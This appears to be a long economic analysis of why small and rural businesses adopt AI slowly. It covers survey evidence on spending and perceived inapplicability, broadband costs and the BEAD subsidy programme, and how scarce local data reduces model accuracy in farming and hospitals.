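In January 2023, 9.6 per cent of businesses with employees had paid for AI, compared with 4 per cent of those without. By December 2025 the shares were 26.1 and 15.3 per cent. The gap had nearly doubled in percentage points, although employers had gone from being 2.4 times as likely to adopt to 1.7 times. JPMorganChase found employers ahead at every level of revenue, so revenue alone does not explain the difference. Employers may adopt more because a second person can try a new tool while the owner gets on with the work. They also have more people who might buy a subscription, so they would have some lead even if each person were equally likely to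 buy one.

### How much do they use it?

Most small firms spend very little on AI. Median spending in 2025 was about $30 a month, and 63 per cent of paying firms spent $40 or less, up from 38 per cent in 2019. Firms that began paying in 2024 had raised their spending only from $20 to $29 a month by 2025. Nearly three-quarters of paying firms bought a single service.

Low spending is weak evidence of shallow use, however. An accountant can get several hours of work a day out of a $20 subscription, while a shop can pay for one and forget about it. Regular payment is slightly better evidence of use. Wheat and colleagues classed firms as consistent users if they paid in at least half the months of a year or were among the top tenth of spenders. In 2025 there were nearly 1.8 consistent users for every sporadic one, up from about 1.2 in 2022–23. Most firms that try AI now seem to keep paying for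 it, though the count would include firms that pay without using it.

The Census Bureau found that most adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions, which is better evidence that use is narrow. In their 2026 paper, Bonney and colleagues also found that 66 per cent of users relied on AI only to assist with existing tasks, rather than to replace tasks or create new ones. Firms that used AI more broadly reported better commercial performance, but this doesn't prove that small firms would do better by using more of it, because successful firms may have more time and money to experiment.

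Some evidence from large companies suggests that smaller companies use AI more intensively once they buy it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, matched American listed companies to customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the centrally administered version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations. Larger companies were more likely to buy it, and the top 5 per cent by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to do so than the rest. But among the buyers, larger companies had fewer active users, fewer messages and less generated text per employee.

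The study supports little more than a guess that small businesses use AI more intensively once they have it. Its median non-adopter had 424 employees, and Chatterji and colleagues warn that the results do not extend to small private firms. The lower use per employee at large companies may also come from their mix of staff. If a retailer buys the product for its head office, its thousands of shop assistants lower the average without anyone at headquarters using it less. Consistent with this explanation, use clearly declines with company size in the measures that divide by all employees, but not in messages per active user.

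Chatterji and colleagues also linked adoption to complementary investment. They added up each company's past spending on sales, management and administration as a rough measure of its organisational capacity. Companies with more of this capacity per employee in 2021 were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise a few years later. The link was weaker, and no longer statistically clear, when they excluded technology companies and others that do a lot of research.

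Companies that had adopted the product by June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it by March 2026. A comparison of how heavily firms use it on one date can therefore look quite different within a year, and a firm with two light users today may come to use it more.

### "AI is not applicable to this business"

The strongest evidence that AI is not a complete break with the past is that so many firms see no use for it. In the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau asked businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months why they had no such plans, and 80.9 per cent said it was not applicable to them. Only 7.3 per cent cited a lack of knowledge about what AI could do, and 4.1 per cent said it was too expensive. About 71 per cent of all businesses had no plans to use AI, so about 57 per cent of American employers outside farming called it inapplicable. The bureau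 did not break this answer down by firm size, but small firms make up nearly all of the total.

The growth in adoption since then doesn't show that these firms were wrong, because the national rate could pass 40 per cent without any of the 57 per cent changing their minds.

The wording of the question accounts for some of the answers. The bureau was still asking only about AI "in producing goods or services", so a roofer who thought AI might help with invoices but not with roofing could truthfully call it inapplicable. The second set of questions, for the winter of 2025–26, also covered other business functions, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's filing *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025). Any "not applicable" figure from that survey would therefore measure something different from the 80.9 per cent.

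The simplest explanation for the rest is that the work is physical, and a chatbot can't do it. In the Federal Reserve's survey, one owner explained the lack of interest in AI by saying "We make cheeseburgers", and another said it had no bearing on hands-on sewing workshops. Bonney and colleagues give barber shops, nail salons and dry cleaners as examples of businesses that may not yet see a use for AI.

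But owners in the same trade disagreed about whether AI was relevant to them. One restaurant owner dismissed it because the business was a restaurant, while another used it for marketing and menu ideas. Suppose a café's staff work a total of 160 hours a week, and AI can help only with the eight hours they spend on rotas, orders, advertising and accounts. If it saves half an hour a week, that is worth about $1,000 a year at $40 an hour, well above the price of a subscription. But if setting it up and checking the results takes 25 hours in the first year, the gain disappears. Owners who call AI "not applicable" may therefore mean that it isn't worth their time.

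*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a study of German employees, supports this reading. It compared two ways of predicting which occupations use AI. An index based only on whether AI could do the tasks explained 14 per cent of the variation between occupations. A second index, which also included whether using AI would be profitable given its cost and workers' productivity relative to their pay, explained almost 60 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the second index, because its estimates of the cost of using AI come partly from data on who had adopted it. Even so, 14 per cent is low enough to suggest that technical feasibility is a poor guide to use.

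Unfamiliarity is harder to measure, because people who don't know what AI can do may not realise it. Bonney and colleagues note that some firms in their data that lacked this knowledge may have answered that AI was not applicable. ICIC, an American organisation that works with inner-city businesses, found that almost three-quarters of small-business owners not using AI cited a lack of knowledge, about ten times the Census share. The samples differ, and the questions probably did too. An owner who can choose "not applicable" may stop there, while one asked to rate a list of obstacles will often agree that lack of knowledge is one.

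Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues could not tell whether owners had reached their view by trying AI or without looking into it, and they suspect that both were common, which seems right. The disagreements within trades show that many owners have some office work that AI could help with, so unfamiliarity must account for part of the 80.9 per cent. But in a business that mainly does physical work, the benefit may be an hour or two a week, and an owner who ignores it isn't making a serious mistake. McElheran and colleagues found that the lack of an applicable use was also among the most common obstacles in factories, where AI can inspect parts and predict breakdowns, so better chatbots would not be enough for those plants.

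### Could agents do the setting up?

AI agents carry out tasks with many steps by operating other software. A chatbot can explain to a plumber how to move customer records into a scheduling program, while an agent could read the old emails, fill in the records, connect the program to the bank account and draft the first invoices. AI would then be doing the complementary work that has made other software expensive for small firms.

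In the earlier example, if an agent does 50 of the owner's 60 hours of preparation, the owner has ten hours left for decisions and checking. With the employees' training unchanged, setup costs $900 instead of $2,900. The business then recovers that cost in under seven months instead of 21, before counting the supplier's charge for the agent. The saving is largest for the smallest firms, because a larger company already has someone on the payroll who could do the preparation.

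Other parts of the work are harder to hand over. The owner still has to decide what to charge and which customers can pay late, and employees have to stop writing appointments in the old diary. Checking the agent's work may also take longer than it seems, since an owner who couldn't have set up the accounts may not notice that the agent has recorded a loan as income. The Kenyan owners who did badly with AI advice could have ignored it, but an agent acts on its own conclusions unless someone stops it.

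Small firms may get AI as a feature of software they already use, without ever deciding to adopt it. In the Federal Reserve's survey, owners mentioned AI appearing in their bookkeeping, graphics and video-call programs, and one was annoyed that they couldn't turn it off. Getting AI this way avoids most of the work of choosing and installing it, but favours firms that already keep their books in software rather than on paper.

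There is little evidence yet of how much agents reduce the work in practice. Even at the large organisations that Chatterji and colleagues studied, ordinary chat produced nearly all of the output up to March 2026, and agents produced only a small part. Companies of that size have technical staff to supervise an agent and correct its mistakes, so success there would not show that agents would work in a firm without such staff.

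## How much of the rural gap is a matter of broadband?

The evidence suggests that a poor internet connection is a serious obstacle to adopting a few technologies and a minor one for most. Rural areas usually get fast connections last, and they also lag in other technology, including AI, which Microsoft estimates is used in rural counties at about half the metropolitan rate. Most AI tools run on a supplier's computers and are used over the internet, so a firm with a poor connection can't make much use of them. But the large majority of American farms without precision agriculture already have some internet access.

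### The cost of a mile of line

A mile of cable costs about the same to build whether it passes fifty homes or two. The Fiber Broadband Association (2026), an American trade group, put the median cost in 2025 at $8 a foot for fibre-optic cable hung on poles and $18 a foot for cable underground. Most of that is labour. Each customer also needs a "drop", the short line from the road to the house. *Rising Costs of Broadband Construction* (POTs and PANs, 2026), a consultancy's blog post on the same survey, puts the average cost of an overhead drop at $338 for those under 100 feet and $400 for those over 500 feet. Underground drops of the same lengths average $556 and $675.

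At those prices a mile of overhead cable costs $42,240 and a mile underground costs $95,040. If every home subscribes, and homes in town need short drops while the others need long ones, the cost per home is:

| Homes per mile | Overhead | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1,183 | $2,457 |
| 5 | $8,848 | $19,683 |
| 2 | $21,520 | $48,195 |

Rural customers don't pay more to make up for this. Suppose each subscriber brings in $40 a month after running costs. Over 25 years at 8 per cent interest, that repays an investment of about $5,120. If every home subscribes, the company needs about nine homes a mile to break even on overhead cable and about 21 on underground cable. If only half subscribe, it needs 18 and 43. The same break-even rule applies here, but to the supplier, and no single customer can meet the threshold.

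National medians are only a rough guide to rural costs. The Fiber Broadband Association's *2025 Fiber Deployment Cost Annual Report* notes that rural lines tend to be cheaper per foot, but low density can still make each home more expensive to reach. Even at $6 a foot, overhead cable passing five homes a mile would cost $6,736 a home.

Large, profitable farms can be among the most expensive customers to connect, partly because their size puts homes far apart. A square farm of 4,000 hectares is nearly four miles across, so a road with such farms on both sides passes about one farmhouse every two miles.

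Broadband can be available to a household or firm without anyone there subscribing, and people can subscribe without changing how they work. A construction subsidy directly affects only availability. A farmer may have fibre at the gate and decline to pay for it, or subscribe and use it mainly for films.

### American businesses in 2000

The early commercial internet shows how large the gap between basic and productive use can be. In *How did Location Affect Adoption of the Commercial Internet*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2003) studied 86,879 American workplaces with more than 100 employees at the end of 2000. Because it excludes small workplaces, the study comes closer than most to isolating the effect of being rural.

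They divided business internet use into two categories. "Participation" meant basic uses such as email, browsing and sharing documents. "Enhancement" meant using the internet to change a firm's internal operations or offer new services, for example by linking its purchasing system to its suppliers. A workplace counted as enhancing only if it showed at least two signs of substantial investment, such as having more than five internet developers or running several e-business applications.

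Participation had reached 88.6 per cent of workplaces, but enhancement only 12.6 per cent. Participation was 90.4 per cent in metropolitan areas of more than a million people, 85.1 per cent in rural areas and 75.5 per cent in the smallest metropolitan areas. Enhancement was 14.7 per cent in the largest areas. The three economists described this rate as nearly 40 per cent above the rural one in their summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2004), so the rural rate must have been between 10 and 11 per cent.

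Most of these differences came from the kinds of business in each place. After controlling for industry and workplace size, Forman and colleagues found that workplaces in medium-sized and large metropolitan areas were 0.5 to 1 percentage point less likely to participate than rural ones, a barely detectable difference. They were 0.8 to 1.1 points more likely to adopt enhancement. The controls reduced the enhancement gap between the largest cities and rural areas from about four points to about one.

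Forman and colleagues attribute the remaining percentage point to differences in access to technical help. Email works the same way everywhere, but a purchasing system has to be adapted to the firm, often by outside specialists, who are easier to find in cities. Slow connections could also have contributed, because broadband was still mainly urban in 2000, although nearly every part of the country had dial-up. The study cannot separate the two explanations. Even if slow connections caused all of the remaining difference, they would account for only about a quarter of the raw gap.

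That bound applies only to fairly large workplaces. A factory with 300 employees could lease a private data line if the local service was poor, but a village accountant could not. Firms that needed the internet might have moved to cities, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Forman and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on 23,436 workplaces listed in the database before 1995, when few firms could have chosen their location with the internet in mind.

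The economic gains were more concentrated than the technology. *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) found a link between advanced internet use and wage growth from 1995 to 2000 only in the 6 per cent of counties that were already wealthy, well educated and populous and had many firms that relied on information technology. In an earlier version of the study (2009), advanced internet use accounted for more than half of these counties' lead in wage growth over the rest of the country.

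This may overstate the internet's effect, since firms in booming counties had more money to spend on technology, and the period ended at the height of the dot-com boom. But it fits the evidence on complementary investment. A connection is more useful where people already have the skills to use it, so better rural connections alone might do little for rural wages.

### Are farms held back by their connections?

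According to the USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service, 85 per cent of American farms had internet access in both 2023 and 2025, so a loss of access can't explain the reported fall in the use of precision agriculture. But the change of survey between those years could have affected the access figure too, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much internet access matters.

In 2025, 78 per cent of farms used no precision practices and 15 per cent had no internet access. Even if every farm without internet access was among that 78 per cent, more than four-fifths of the farms not using precision practices were online.

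However, being online may just mean having a smartphone. Only 55 per cent of farms had broadband by telephone line, cable or fibre, while 74 per cent had mobile data plans and 24 per cent used satellite internet. Many had more than one kind of connection. In principle, more than half of the farms without precision tools could lack a wired broadband connection.

States where more farms have wired broadband have only slightly more precision agriculture, which suggests that wired broadband is not the main constraint. Across the 41 states and groups of states in the survey, the correlation is about 0.2, and it almost disappears without North Dakota, which ranks first on both. In Nebraska, 54 per cent of farms have wired broadband and 41 per cent use precision practices. In Tennessee, the shares are 65 and 12 per cent. The obvious reason is that Nebraska grows far more grain on large fields, where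 the equipment pays best. Such differences between states could also hide a real effect of broadband.

At the county level, however, *Trends and Drivers of Precision Agriculture Adoption* (Wongpiyabovorn, Wang and Oyebanji, 2026) found that internet access and farm size both had statistically significant effects on adoption, using data from the 2022 Census of Agriculture. The national adoption rate in that census was 12.2 per cent, less than half the 27 per cent in the 2023 survey, so the two sources can't have measured adoption in the same way.

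This is better evidence than a comparison of states because it accounts for farm size and who the farmers are. But it still compares different places at a single date. Farmers who invest in machinery may also be more likely to pay for a good connection, and richer soil in a county could encourage both. County averages also don't show whether the farms with good connections are the ones with the equipment.

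Studies that use the timing of network construction are more convincing about cause, because a firm's enthusiasm for technology seldom determines when a line reaches it. The British study of cloud computing used the arrival of fibre this way. In Norway, a public programme with limited funds brought broadband to some areas years before others. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, found that when firms used broadband, skilled workers became more productive and better paid, while unskilled workers did worse. Broadband clearly can change how firms work, but neither study concerned farm machinery, and the Norwegian result is another sign that the benefit depends on skills.

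### Which tools need a live connection?

Farmers who have adopted precision tools rarely mention broadband as a reason. In the 2023 survey that Lim and colleagues analysed, the share of farms that did so was 3 per cent each for autosteering, variable-rate application, and yield monitors and maps. It was 7 per cent for drones and 1 per cent for milking robots. But 38 per cent of farms using wearable livestock devices, which track an animal's location, temperature or feeding, said broadband had influenced the decision.

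The answers leave out any farm that gave up on a tool for want of a connection, and people tend not to name things they take for granted, as few would give electricity as their reason for buying a refrigerator. Even so, the contrast between the tools is large, and it roughly matches what each one needs in order to work:

| Tool | Connection needed |
|---|---|
| Autosteering | A positioning signal from satellites, sometimes with corrections by radio or mobile phone |
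| Yield monitor | Positioning signal only; the data can stay on the machine until later |
| Variable-rate application | Positioning signal, and a map loaded in advance |
| Drone survey | None in flight, but a large upload if an online service processes the images |
| Wearable livestock device | A weak link to a local hub, or a fast one for live analysis of large amounts of data |
| Chatbot | A live link, though a mobile signal is enough for text |
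| Watching a driverless machine by video | A fast and reliable link for as long as the machine works |

A slow connection delays the use of several of these tools but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a drone survey produces 10 gigabytes of images. Uploading them takes about 13 minutes at 100 megabits a second and nearly four and a half hours at 5 megabits a second. The delay matters little to a farmer who can leave the upload running overnight, but it may make the survey useless to one who wants to spray that afternoon.

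Fibre to the farmhouse also doesn't connect a tractor two miles away. Machines that send data while they move depend on mobile or satellite coverage in the fields, which household broadband figures don't measure. Field coverage matters little for most of today's equipment but would matter a good deal for driverless machines, whose economics depend on one person supervising several at once.

The AI tools that small firms most often buy need the least bandwidth. A chatbot's written answer contains very little data, so a rural business with a weak but steady mobile signal can use a chatbot almost as well as a business in a city. Slow broadband is therefore a poor explanation for low chatbot use in places with mobile coverage. It better explains low use of AI inspection services that rely on live video from a workshop.

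### What satellite service changes

Satellite internet removes the cost of running a line to each home. SpaceX's Starlink connects customers through a rooftop receiver and a large fleet of satellites in low orbit. Once the satellites are up, a home at the end of a ten-mile road costs about as much to serve as a home in a village.

Satellite service has limited capacity, which customers in the same area share, so unlike fibre it works best where customers are few. It can also reach a field or a moving machine. It would suit the farmhouses in the worked example with two homes a mile, which no fibre company would connect without a subsidy.

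Satellite customers still have to pay for a subscription and need a clear view of the sky, and the service doesn't bring a technician to the district. Places where satellite service has recently arrived would provide a useful test. If poor connections were the main cause of the rural delay, the gap should close fairly quickly there.

### Rural electrification

The United States faced the same problem with electricity. In the mid-1930s only about one farm in ten had mains power, compared with more than eight in ten homes elsewhere. Private utilities saw little profit in building lines to scattered farms. From 1935 the federal Rural Electrification Administration made low-interest loans, mostly to customer-owned cooperatives, and by the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had power.

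*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2015) measured the early effects of Rural Electrification Administration loans by comparing changes within counties during the 1930s. The number of farm homes with electricity doubled in five years. The loans raised crop output and productivity and helped keep farmland values from falling, but had much smaller effects on the rest of the local economy.

Lewis and Severnini (2020), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, studied the spread of the power grid between 1930 and 1960. Farm employment, the farm population and rural property values rose soon after electricity arrived. Counties that got electricity early kept growing faster for decades after the rest of the country had also been connected. They estimate that the benefits exceeded the costs even in thinly populated areas.

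Broadband will probably affect farms less than electrification did. Electricity replaced hand pumps and hand milking, and farms without it had few good substitutes. Most farms today already have some kind of internet access, so a new fibre line improves their existing service. The electrification programme also lent money for wiring homes, so it helped finance the use of electricity as well as its supply.

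### The BEAD programme

The main American subsidy for rural broadband is the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. States choose companies to connect homes and businesses that lack adequate service, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, supervises them. The programme has been slow. Its first connection, in Nebraska on 14 May 2026, came 1,641 days after President Biden signed the law in November 2021, according to the Free State Foundation's *Revised BEAD Program Connects its First Location* (2026). The electrification programme took not much longer to double the number of connected farm homes.

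The NTIA had approved every state's plan by the end of August 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *With all BEAD Plans Approved* (2026) reports that the plans would spend $18.19 billion to serve 3.79 million locations, or about $4,800 each. Fibre would go to 62.9 per cent of them, satellite service to 21.9 per cent and fixed wireless, which uses radio masts, to 13.3 per cent. Cable would serve the rest. The Trump administration had revised the rules in 2025 to let cheaper technologies compete with fibre on equal terms.

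The approved networks still have to be built. By the end of June, companies had withdrawn from projects covering at least 54,000 locations, and the states had to find replacements. Construction costs are also rising. POTs and PANs says that if they increase by 10 per cent a year, fibre built in the fourth year will cost a third more than fibre built in the first, and that some bidders probably did not allow for this.

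About $22.5 billion will be left over. States had planned to spend some of it on helping people use broadband and on training workers, but the administration withdrew approval for those activities in June 2025. In September 2026 the NTIA assigned part of the money to a new round of bidding for locations that earlier rounds had missed, and postponed a decision on other uses (Neenan, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). The Vernonburg Group, a consultancy, later estimated that 900,000 locations remained and would cost another $5.3 billion to reach (Neenan, 2026, *Vernonburg Estimates 900K Remaining BEAD Locations, $5.3 Billion in Extra Deployment Costs*). So far the programme is paying to make broadband available, and leaving customers to subscribe and put it to productive use.

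In November 2026, SpaceX gave up about $738 million in the programme's grants for satellite service but offered to serve the same 476,000 or so locations without them (Neenan, 2026, *SpaceX Declines BEAD Winnings, Wants to Serve Locations at No Cost*). *Starlink Walks Away from BEAD* (POTs and PANs, 2026) reports that it would still provide free receivers. The company objected to financial reporting and to penalties for default. Some states wanted it to pay for a replacement provider at any location it failed to serve, which it said could cost tens of times more than the grant. That is plausible, because the grants averaged $1,550 a location and underground fibre in the example with two homes a mile costs 31 times as much.

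States may accept the new terms or invite other bids, but those bids must come at a cost "comparable to" what SpaceX would have received. Fibre companies could seldom compete, because $1,550 pays for only 194 feet of overhead cable at $8 a foot. An NTIA official thought Amazon's satellite service or a fixed wireless company might be able to. Critics in Neenan (2026), *Fiber ISPs, Advocates Don't Like SpaceX's BEAD Deal*, object that accepting the terms would keep subsidised competitors out and could leave communities dependent on one company for up to 14 years.

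Those critics include the fibre industry's trade association, which wants the work, but the concern about enforcement is reasonable. The proposed contract keeps performance tests and minimum service standards but drops the financial penalties. Households that would otherwise have waited years for a cable may get a usable connection within months. If the service later slows as more customers join, their state will have less power to make SpaceX improve it.

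## Why does automation work less well where data are scarce?

A rural business with a good connection can use the same AI tools as a city firm, but they may make more mistakes for the rural business. Data can be scarce in two ways. The supplier may have few examples from a certain kind of user, which makes the system less accurate for those users. The user may also have too few records to adjust the system or find out whether it helps.

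Small users tend to have too few records of their own. A supplier may have enough examples from its other customers, but this depends more on how closely the user resembles those customers than on the user's size. A large farm in an unusual climate may therefore be worse served than a small clinic with ordinary patients. Low margins don't make data scarce. A supermarket chain, for example, earns little on each sale but records millions of sales.

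### How error falls with more examples

Many AI systems learn from labelled examples, such as satellite images on which someone has outlined the fields. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels. With few examples, the model partly fits coincidences that do not recur in new cases. More examples reduce this problem, with diminishing returns. A common approximation is

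error = E + a × n⁻ᵇ

where n is the number of examples, a and b determine how fast the error falls, and E is the error that remains however many examples there are. If E is 5 per cent, a is 100 per cent and b is 0.5, the error is 15 per cent with 100 examples, 6 per cent with 10,000 and 5.1 per cent with a million.

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, 2026) also found that accuracy levelled off as training data increased, in this case when mapping farmland in Maine. A model trained on 60,000 labelled pixels came within about 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of one trained on 8.6 million. A supplier may therefore need only a modest number of examples from small users, provided the examples are varied, since thousands of pixels from one field would add little.

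Suppliers may have little reason to collect data from small customers. If 97 per cent of a supplier's cases come from large farms and 3 per cent from small ones, cutting the error rate on small farms from 30 to 20 per cent would raise overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Small fields

Extra examples can't help when the images lack the necessary detail. Corley, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fields of the Planet*, compared how well a model outlines fields in two kinds of satellite image, using the same training method for both. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show the ground in squares 10 metres wide, while commercial images from the company Planet use squares of about 3 metres. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many fields the model found, with a penalty for invented ones, with how closely the outlines matched. The averages for ten countries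 were:

| Images | Fields under 0.5 ha | 0.5–2 ha | 2 ha or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, 10 m | 5.8 | 25.3 | 33.8 |
| Free, resampled to a finer grid | 11.8 | 33.7 | 36.1 |
| Commercial, 3 m | 15.7 | 39.2 | 52.0 |

Small fields probably score low mainly because they cover so few of the 10-metre squares. A field 50 metres square covers only 25, and 16 of those lie along its edge. When Corley and colleagues drew the true boundaries on a 10-metre grid, without using any model, only 7.5 per cent of the smallest fields remained separate from their neighbours, compared with 88.3 per cent on a 3-metre grid. A lack of small fields in the training data is probably a lesser cause, since about two-thirds of the 29,149 fields in one of the study's checks were under half a hectare.

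Resampling the free images to a finer grid adds no new information, but it achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement on small fields. The outlines were still off by about 30 metres on average, compared with 7 metres for the commercial images. Planet normally charges for the commercial images, so accuracy on small fields costs more.

The disadvantage is smaller on easier tasks, such as recognising a crop, which doesn't require the system to separate each field from the next. *Satellite-based Rabi rice paddy field mapping in India* (2025) reports 91.9 per cent accuracy in identifying rice on fields under 0.2 hectares in the state of Telangana, compared with 98.7 per cent on fields of 0.8 to 4 hectares.

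### Places unlike the training data

A model can also fail where conditions differ from those in its training data, because the patterns it learned to associate with the right answer may mean something else there.

Robinson, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2026), in *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10 m resolution*, used a model trained on 24 countries, 17 of them European, to map fields worldwide. They scored the map from 0 to 1, combining the share of mapped farmland that is real with the share of real farmland that is mapped. Southern Finland scored 0.83. Lapland, in Finland's far north, scored below 0.13 because the map showed forest clearings, bogs and wet meadows as fields.

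Robinson and colleagues also released a version of the map that leaves out areas where the results look unreliable. This filter kept every field at a site in the French grain region of Beauce and none at a site in the Ethiopian highlands, although the unfiltered outlines there visibly matched real smallholdings. The filter removes many errors, but it may leave people in places missing from the training data with no map. The training data also included nothing from North America, China or Australia, so large commercial farms can go unmapped too.

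### A regional hospital in Australia

Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, tested a system meant to help health authorities follow trends in self-harm. It flags cases in the notes nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. The developers had trained it at a large hospital in Melbourne. On later notes from that hospital, 77 per cent of the cases it flagged were real, and it caught 76 per cent of all cases. At a regional hospital 150 kilometres from the city, the figures were 71 and 73 per cent. An overall measure of accuracy, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.84 to 0.78.

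Self-harm at the regional hospital more often involved taking medicines, and the nurses' notes were about twice as long. A new model trained only on the regional hospital's notes needed six years of them to score 0.85. A model trained on those notes and the Melbourne data together scored only 0.81, so the larger training set, most of which came from elsewhere, gave a worse result.

Rozova and colleagues estimate that labelling six years of notes takes 6,320 hours. That seems too high, because at their own rate of up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes, 6,320 hours would cover all ten years of notes they collected. Six years would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. The hospital sees more than 30,000 emergency patients a year. A hospital that sees 3,000 would need about 60 years to collect as many notes as this one does in six.

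Such losses are common in medicine. Many studies score a model by the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found that these scores often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 at outside hospitals, and that only a third of studies had tested their models there.

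A hospital may still lose very little by using a model trained elsewhere if its patients resemble those in the training data. In the Dutch study *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, one hospital's own model had a ranking score of 0.709, and a model from another hospital scored 0.705 on the same patients.

### How far general-purpose models help

General-purpose models need fewer local examples because they have already learned from a large amount of other data. The Maine study used AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square as 64 numbers. A simple classifier using those numbers distinguished farmland from other land with about 93.7 per cent accuracy. *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (2026) found that TESSERA, a similar model, worked well in a smallholder region but still needed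 consistent, high-quality local labels.

Diagnosing crop disease is harder. *SAGE* (2026) tested one of Anthropic's Claude models on photographs of diseased plants. Given only a photograph and a list of possible diseases, the model named the right one for 31 per cent of soybean images and 42 per cent of corn images. Adding written notes on symptoms and up to eight reference photographs raised these figures to 49 and 60 per cent. This small amount of extra information helped a good deal, but a farmer deciding what to spray would need better accuracy.

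The soybean test used only 74 images, so its margin of error is about 11 points. A better underlying model helped more than the notes or reference photographs did, and newer models may well score higher. The evidence is weaker for minor crops because the tests covered only soybean, corn, tomato and mango. The notes came from English-language pages, mostly American, which contain less about crops grown mainly elsewhere.

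Results conflict on how well models transfer between hospitals. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next event in a patient's record, then used them to predict outcomes such as death or kidney treatment. Moving such a model between hospital systems reduced its ranking score by 0.025, compared with 0.079 for a conventional model. But in *FoMoH* (2025), a model developed on Stanford's records did worse at Columbia's medical centre than both a locally trained version and a conventional model.

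Differences in record-keeping may explain the disagreement. The hospitals in Burkhart and colleagues' study had first converted their records to a common format, while Columbia's records contained about four times as many distinct events a year as Stanford's. Both studies also appear to have used outcomes from the receiving hospital in a final training step, so general-purpose models seem to reduce the need for local examples without eliminating it.

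### Adjusting a tool to local patients

Even an accurate tool may need different settings in different places. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined a warning score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cutoff that would catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across institutions. A hospital that copied another's cutoff could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with false alarms.

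Choosing the right setting requires records. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) studied one urban centre and two rural hospitals in the same Tennessee network. All three used a model that predicts whether a patient will die or return unexpectedly within 30 days. Recalibrating the model means adjusting its predicted risks so that, for example, one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent does die or return unexpectedly in that time.

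| Hospital | Ranking score | Records needed to recalibrate | Records available, yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban centre | 0.63 | 14,244 | 42,303 |
| Larger rural hospital | 0.68 | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Smaller rural hospital | 0.56 | 15,299 | 905 |

The model ranked patients best at the larger rural hospital, so being rural did not in itself make it less accurate. But a year's records were not enough for either rural hospital to meet the statistical guideline for recalibrating the model. At 2024 patient numbers, one hospital would need about three and a half years of records and the other nearly ten, and treatments and patients may change considerably in a decade.

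Local records can be useful even when there are fewer than the guideline recommends. Brown and colleagues also simulated networks from American intensive-care data and measured the calibration error for each group of hospitals, where 0 is perfect. In three north-eastern groups with less than half the recommended records, recalibrating with those records cut the error by between half and four-fifths. In the group of the smallest southern hospitals, however, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.77. A hospital with few records may not have enough left after recalibrating to check whether its error fell or rose.

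Simpler models need fewer records. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) compared a model with most of its settings fixed in advance with one that had to estimate all of them. The first needed 1,110 patients, which 12 of the 33 hospitals had. The second needed 6,043, more than any of the hospitals had. Some tasks also need little data. *A Small Dataset May Go a Long Way* (2025) argues that even small hospitals can collect enough data to predict the length of procedures more accurately than staff can, although the study took place at a large university hospital.

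### Can a shop tell whether a tool works?

Suppose a shop's weekly sales typically vary by 20 per cent around their average, and a tool raises them by 3 per cent. To detect the effect, the owner compares weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give a widely used rule for the number of weeks needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the normal variation and δ is the effect. The rule gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and a 5 per cent chance of seeming to find one when the tool does nothing (the significance level). In this example, n is 16 × 0.20² / 0.03², or about 711.

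The owner therefore needs 711 weeks with the tool and 711 without, about 27 years in total. A chain of about 1,420 shops could give the tool to a random half of them, compare each shop with its own usual sales, and get an answer in a week.

The calculation treats each week's sales as independent, but good weeks often follow good weeks. If sales in successive weeks had a correlation of 0.3, an owner who traded for one long period without the tool and then one long period with it would need about 51 years. Alternating weeks with and without the tool would cancel out much of the slow drift and reduce the time to about 15 years, but only if the tool's effect stopped as soon as the owner switched it off.

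Most owners would compare sales before and after buying the tool. If weekly sales are independent, as originally assumed, an owner who knew the shop's normal average exactly would need about 356 weeks with the tool, or nearly seven years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting its effect. With only five years of earlier records, the average is too uncertain for any amount of later data to give that chance. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the tool's effect from other changes. If the shop's prices rose by 3 per cent and customers bought as much as before, the tool would seem to have worked.

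Larger effects are much easier to detect, because doubling the effect divides the number of weeks by four:

| Increase in sales | Weeks needed in each group | Time for one shop |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 711 | 27 years |
| 6% | 178 | 7 years |
| 10% | 64 | 2½ years |
| 20% | 16 | 32 weeks |

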